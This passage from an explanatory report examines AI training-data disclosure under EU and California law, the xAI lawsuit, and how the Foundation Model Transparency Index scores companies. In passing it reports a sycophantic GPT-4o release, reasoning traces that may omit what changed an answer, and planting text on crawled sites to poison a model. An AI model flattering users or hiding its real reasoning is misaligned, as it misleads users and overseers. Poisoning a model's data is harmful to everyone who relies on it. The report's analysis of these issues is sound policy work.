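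Companies have published many more summaries since then. The lab had found 39 by August 7 and 80 by early December, when it listed them in *GPAI Training Transparency*. MiniMax was the only Chinese company on the list in August, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since joined. The lab also counts models that it thinks need a summary but don't seem to have one. There were 20 of these in August and 46 in December, about a third of the combined total each time. The share is rough because one summary can cover several models and the lab may have missed some documents. The lab describes the summaries as very difficult to find, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act.

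The summaries from the largest companies still get mediocre grades.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
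| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The best summaries come mostly from small or publicly backed developers, so the template doesn't prevent a clear answer. But these developers may have less to lose by being open, and some chose their data with disclosure in mind.

### Enforcement and the California lawsuit

Companies seem to have published summaries because enforcement was approaching. In March 2026, an EU official said larger companies had been hesitant to share information, including the summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) July 30, three days before the AI Office gained its powers.

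The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) puts the number of companies in the dozens. Companies can be fined for not answering or for giving misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The office can therefore request details that a vague summary leaves out, but this won't help the novelist unless the office makes the company publish a better summary.

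California's law sets no penalty of its own. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a legislative analysis expected the state to rely on its Unfair Competition Law instead. The disclosure law's future depends on a lawsuit xAI filed in December 2025. The company argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its property without compensation by making it reveal trade secrets. California replies that the law requires only factual, high-level descriptions of a product.

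In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge treated the disclosures as likely commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection, and criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on November 18 but had not published a decision by November 28. One of its judges asked where the state's power to demand information would end. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the ruling could affect disclosure laws well beyond training data.

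### The companies' reasons for secrecy

xAI makes the competitive argument most openly. In its lawsuit, it called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It later argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. This is plausible for a specialised dataset that a company paid experts to write, or for the exact mixture of data and the methods of filtering it. It is much weaker for public websites, which rivals can crawl too. xAI has itself published summaries in both California and the EU, apparently without giving away anything valuable. That may be because the summaries are so vague, so the real dispute is over how much more detail a government can demand.

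Companies also have an obvious legal reason for secrecy, although they seldom state it. A list of books would give authors evidence for a lawsuit, and Anthropic settled one such suit for $1.5 billion, according to the index. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative told California lawmakers that they should not make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data (Wu, 2025, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*). The representative pointed instead to the company's agreements with news organisations. California's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), introduced that February, proposed letting copyright owners sue a developer that failed to give them a list of materials, for at least $1,000 per violation.

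Authors and publishers can sue on suspicion even when a company keeps its training data secret. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have done so over Grok. A court can then order the company to disclose what it used, but this is slow and depends on the company's own search. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period in one case, and that the judge said the idea it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

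A publisher without evidence that its work was used may not get a ruling on whether training was lawful. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's top court considered a claim against Google by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher. The adviser concluded that the questions about training were hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). A list of crawled websites could have provided that evidence or shown that the claim was mistaken.

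There are also security reasons to withhold some details. Someone who knows which small websites a company will crawl next could plant text there to influence the model. Publishing the data itself would spread any private or illegal material in it. These risks justify withholding future crawling plans and the raw files, but not the names of large sites that anyone would guess. Secrecy also creates security risks. AI researchers who support California's law argue that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and copies of the tests used to judge the model, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's summary for Grok has a section on removing illegal content that doesn't mention removing images of child sexual abuse.

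A private search service would avoid some of these conflicts. The novelist could submit a passage and learn whether it was in the data, while the company kept the full list secret. Rivals could try to reconstruct the list by submitting many passages, so the company would have to limit searches and check who was asking. An independent auditor would also have to confirm that the service searched all the data.

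### What a complete record would settle

If a company published every document it had trained the model on, with its source and date, the novelist could search for an unusual sentence from her book. A match would show that the data contained at least that passage, and the listed source might be a pirate site. If she found nothing, the model could still have learned her plot from reviews. She would also have to trust that the company had published everything, which outsiders could not easily check.

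The woman with the blood pressure tablets could search the same record for ibuprofen. She would probably find thousands of pages, some telling readers to ask a pharmacist first and others not mentioning it. To find out whether one page affected her answer, someone would have to compare the model with a version trained without that page. If D is all the training data and d is the page,

effect of d = P(answer | model trained on D) − P(answer | model trained on D without d)

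Measuring the second probability requires training the model again. If each training run used as much energy as AI21 reported, testing 1,000 pages this way would take 570 to 760 million kilowatt-hours. Researchers can approximate such effects with less computation.

Even exact results could mislead her. If 1,000 pages give the same advice, removing any one of them will hardly change the answer, so each page would seem to have no effect even though the model learned the advice from all of them. To find their joint effect, someone would have to remove them as a group, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups to choose from. The answer also depended on how she worded her question and on the system prompt, and neither would be in the record.

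## What transparency indices measure

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a good guide to how much companies reveal about building their models. It is less useful for judging whether a chatbot's users can get answers to their own questions, because few of its 100 points depend on that.

### How the scoring works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each yes. Of these, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests, risks and release, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use and the company's policies. Each indicator comes with criteria and a sample answer that would earn the point.

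In spring 2025, the team asked 23 companies to report on their leading model. Seven did, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. One company declined because it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another because its staff were too busy. The team used public documents to write reports for six more companies that it considered too important to leave out. Two researchers then independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and settled their 138 disagreements by discussion.

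The companies could then reply. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points at this stage, nearly a quarter of the final average score, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Replies correct mistakes, but they also favour companies with staff available to write them. The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54 points, and the other six average 25. The researchers suggest this gap exists because companies can put unpublished information in their own reports, and because those unwilling to write one may be more secretive anyway.

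A company earns points on a transparency index for disclosing its practices, whatever those practices are. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives Anthropic the point on detecting AI-written text because the company acknowledges that it does not watermark text. Anthropic also earned the point on legal protection for outside researchers with a policy that does not cover model testing. This scoring is consistent for an index of openness, but it means that a high score is not evidence of good conduct.

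### The December 2025 scores

The mean score was 40.69 out of 100. The table also lists each company's points for its model behaviour policy, the category closest to what chatbot users see.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Behaviour policy (of 4) | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 4 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 4 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 | Index team |
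| Google | 41 | 3 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 3 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 3 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | 3 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | 1 | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | 3 | Index team |

The paper gives two scores each for Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28), and the higher ones are correct. Meta scored 60 in 2024, and the index's own site, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists a fall of 29 points, which gives 31. The totals in the table add up to 529, which divided by the 13 companies gives the published mean of 40.69. With 43 and 28, the mean would be 40.23.

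Companies earned only 15% of the points for data properties, such as the size of the training data and the languages in it, but 67% of the points for behaviour policy. The researchers think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. But IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so companies evidently have some choice about what they disclose.

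IBM followed the format of the sample answers in almost every disclosure. The Stanford centre has partnerships with both IBM and Google. The researchers say the partnerships did not affect the scores, and anyone can compare the published reports with the criteria. IBM is also one of four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses. These four average 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, average 30. The researchers suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks, and so has more reason to ask how it was made.

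The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the index's site. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in a journal in 2026, is the same study and covers models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. The researchers expect EU law to make companies more open about training data, but these scores were compiled too early to reflect any such change.

### Where the five complaints fit

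The next table matches each complaint with the closest indicators.

| Complaint | Closest indicators | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Intermediate tokens | 1 | The trace, a summary, or a reason for withholding both |
| Unseen instructions | System prompt | 1 | The full text for at least one way of using the model, with its context |
| Unannounced changes | Changelog, versioning protocol, quantisation | 3 | A record of versions, rules for updating and retiring them, and the numerical precision of the model that customers get |
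| Unexplained refusals | Model behaviours, permitted uses, enforcement process, enforcement statistics | 4 | General rules, and how the company enforces them |
| Training secrecy | All upstream indicators | 34 | Details of data, labour, computing power, energy, methods and cost |

Someone else might match a few indicators differently, but the imbalance would remain. A company would lose two points for hiding its reasoning traces and system prompts without explanation, and 34 for revealing nothing upstream. The totals are therefore a poor measure of what users can see. For example, Writer came second overall with two of the four behaviour points, while xAI tied for last with three.

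Even the 34 upstream points would not answer the novelist's question about her book. For most kinds of data, a company has to name only its five largest sources. The sample answer for public datasets names two, including Common Crawl, the web archive that OpenAI also lists for Astra. A company could earn the point with that answer, and she still wouldn't know whether the archive includes her book. The indicator on web crawling is more useful to her because it requires instructions for opting out. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* awards Google this point for Google-Extended, a setting that lets publishers keep their pages out of training for future Gemini models.

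The point for intermediate tokens is easy to earn. In the sample answer, a company gets it by explaining that it withholds most of its model's reasoning to prevent distillation. That kind of explanation isn't enough for training data. Anthropic got no point when it said it kept the names of its public datasets secret to protect its competitive position.

The paper doesn't list which companies earned the point for intermediate tokens, but its other figures imply that all seven companies that wrote their own reports did, including OpenAI and Google, which withhold their raw traces. On six indicators that depend on something public, the seven averaged 4.6 points, or 32 in total. All seven earned the points for changelogs and terms of use, three released their weights, and only IBM released its training code, which accounts for 18 points (7 + 7 + 3 + 1). The remaining 14 must come from the last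 two indicators, intermediate tokens and guidance on responsible use, so all seven earned both.

Anthropic earned the token point too. It reported that about 95% of Claude 4's thought processes were short enough to show in full and that the rest were summarised. Its newest models return an empty thinking block by default, but Anthropic could keep the point under these rules by giving a reason. Mistral earned no points for behaviour policy, including this one.

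AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM earned all four behaviour points, so they must have earned the one for system prompts. Anthropic qualified with the prompt for Claude Opus 4 in its chat apps. The criteria require the full text, but Willison's *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) discusses leaked instructions for Claude's tools that Anthropic had not published.

Meta probably earned the system prompt point as well. It got three of the four behaviour points, and the paper reports that Meta gave no list of permitted and prohibited behaviours for Llama 4, which would explain the missing point. But the Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that Meta did not disclose the prompt it used in its own service. Both can be true because the criteria require a prompt for only one way of using the model, and people can also download Llama and run it themselves. Meta could therefore earn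 the point without telling users of its chatbot what instructions the chatbot was given.

### Why every company earned the changelog point

To earn the changelog point, a company must publish a version-by-version record of new features, fixes or performance improvements. The criteria don't require it to report changes that made the model worse, or to cover the product layer. They also don't require anyone to check that the record is complete.

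OpenAI's answer shows how little the scorers could verify. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company says its release notes page "chronicles every model update" and cites an entry from June 10, 2025. Less than two months earlier, it had released the flattering version of GPT-4o without announcing it. The scorers accepted the answer, which met their criteria because the page exists and has dated entries.

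Anthropic earned the point with its API release notes, which are useful to programmers, but people using a Claude app or Claude Code would need different records. Even Claude Code's changelog omitted two of the changes that led to the complaints of spring 2026. A company can therefore earn the point even when its users are right that it changed something without telling them.

The versioning point distinguishes companies better, because six missed it: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. To earn it, a company must explain how it labels, updates and retires versions, and how it tells users. OpenAI earned it partly by explaining how plain names such as "o3" differ from pinned versions. But companies earn the point for having a rule, and OpenAI's rule allows the model behind a plain name to change automatically.

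Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned the point for quantisation. Anthropic called the information proprietary. Users who suspect that a company is serving them a compressed model have no published figure to check, so in this case the index does record a gap that matters to them.

### What replaced justification and appeals

In earlier editions, the indicators on usage policies covered justification and appeals. A later edition replaced these with one on enforcement statistics and one on how policies vary by region. The new indicators help outsiders compare companies, but neither requires a company to give a reason to the person affected.

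Some of the statistics still include appeals. Anthropic earned the enforcement point by reporting about 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals. If the three figures cover the same cases, about 5% of the bans led to an appeal, and about 3% of the appeals succeeded. We can't tell from these totals whether the success rate was low because most bans were correct or because the reviews were strict. The figures also cover people who lost their accounts, so they don't include the biology teacher whose question about venom failed but who still has an account.

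No indicator covers whether a user learns why a particular request failed. Anthropic earned a point for disclosing a system prompt with the instruction that when Claude can't or won't help, "it does not say why or what it could lead to", because explanations come across as preachy. Anthropic did tell Claude to make clear which parts of a request it would not do. The index did not record that the first instruction kept users from getting reasons.

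### Whether transparency fell

The researchers announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The mean score had fallen from 58 to 40.69, mostly because the index covered different companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were new to the index and averaged 21.5 points, while some companies from 2024 had left it. Scores can be compared directly for eight companies that were in both editions.

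| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Mean | 52.9 | 47.1 | −5.8 |

AI21 Labs is the ninth company to appear in both editions, and its score fell by less than 10 points, so including it barely changes the result. The companies in both editions lost about six points on average, roughly a third of the headline fall.

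Even those six points do not reflect a like-for-like comparison, because the test had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and only nine stayed the same. The researchers compared some companies' answers to these nine but gave no total that would show a trend.

The team had good reasons for the redesign. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", which is too vague to be useful. It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The team also added subjects that had become important, such as AI-generated training data, and required published code before counting a test as repeatable by outsiders. Some changes made points easier to get. Companies that had disclosed nothing about their data sources had to name only the top five, and a company could earn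 some points by explaining that a supplier held the information. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could therefore gain or lose points.

The earlier rise is doubtful for a similar reason. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition, and the mean score rose from 37 to 58. But in 2024 companies wrote their own reports for the first time, and on average they disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. They became more open partly because someone had asked them directly. Some of that gain was likely to disappear when fewer companies agreed to write reports in 2025.

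Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence of decline than the averages. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power and AI21 Labs said it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but neither gave that information in 2025. Other missing disclosures affect users more directly. Amazon had promised to notify customers of new versions and give them time to switch, but it disclosed no versioning protocol for its newer Nova models. OpenAI had described how reviewers and automated systems enforce its usage rules, with warnings and suspensions for repeat offenders, but for o3 it offered little more than a sentence on when the model can refuse to generate an image.

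The paper presents these as examples and doesn't count the total number of disclosures companies withdrew. Some of the changes also reflect a different product being scored. Mistral, for instance, lost the point for open weights because the team scored an open model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline: Meta, Mistral and OpenAI disclosed less about their leading models, while IBM and Writer disclosed more.

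### An index built from users' questions

Other current schemes also start from what companies do. The Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, for example, lets businesses that build or use AI describe how they manage risk. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins with how the company defines and classifies risks, which is more useful to a risk manager than to someone whose request has failed. The AI Accountability Lab's grades for training summaries come closer to users' concerns because they include a separate mark for whether people can find and understand the information.

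The Stanford team's work shows why ease of finding information deserves a separate score. The researchers also had an AI agent search the public documents of the six companies that didn't write reports. The agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the team found information that the agent had missed on an average of eight. People still had to discard the agent's irrelevant results. If experts who search for weeks overlook published information, the woman asking about ibuprofen is unlikely to find it during a chat.

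An index built from users' questions would therefore test whether people get correct answers. It could replace each yes-or-no point with a measured rate.

| Complaint | What the index could measure |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | How often a visible trace mentions a hint that is known to have changed the answer |
| Unseen instructions | How much of the text placed above their question users can read from inside the chat |
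| Unannounced changes | How many known changes the company announced by the day they took effect |
| Unexplained refusals | How often people correctly identify what stopped a request |
| Training secrecy | How often a company correctly says whether a given work or conversation was in the data |

Anthropic earned the Stanford changelog point, but it would score one out of four on the spring 2026 changes to Claude Code, counting the hidden reasoning. Outsiders know about two of those changes only because Anthropic later published an account of what went wrong. A company that never admitted an unannounced change could get a better score because fewer of its changes would be known. Scoring companies fairly would require an auditor with access to each company's internal records. The tests for refusals and training data would also need an auditor, since outsiders usually can't tell which answers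 are correct.

The index's designers would also have to decide how much each complaint should count. If they followed the choices in Smith and colleagues' survey, a plain explanation of the answer would count for much more than training data. That would suit someone in the middle of a task, but it would do little to protect the people who label training data. The Stanford index has an indicator for what those workers earn, which few users would think to ask about. The two indices would serve different people, and a company could score well on one and badly on the other.

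The amount of work is another obstacle to testing live chatbots. The 2025 edition took the Stanford team a year, and most of its evidence was in documents that didn't change before they could be scored. Tests of a live chatbot can go out of date as soon as the company edits a system prompt, so the evaluators would have to repeat them throughout the year and date every result.
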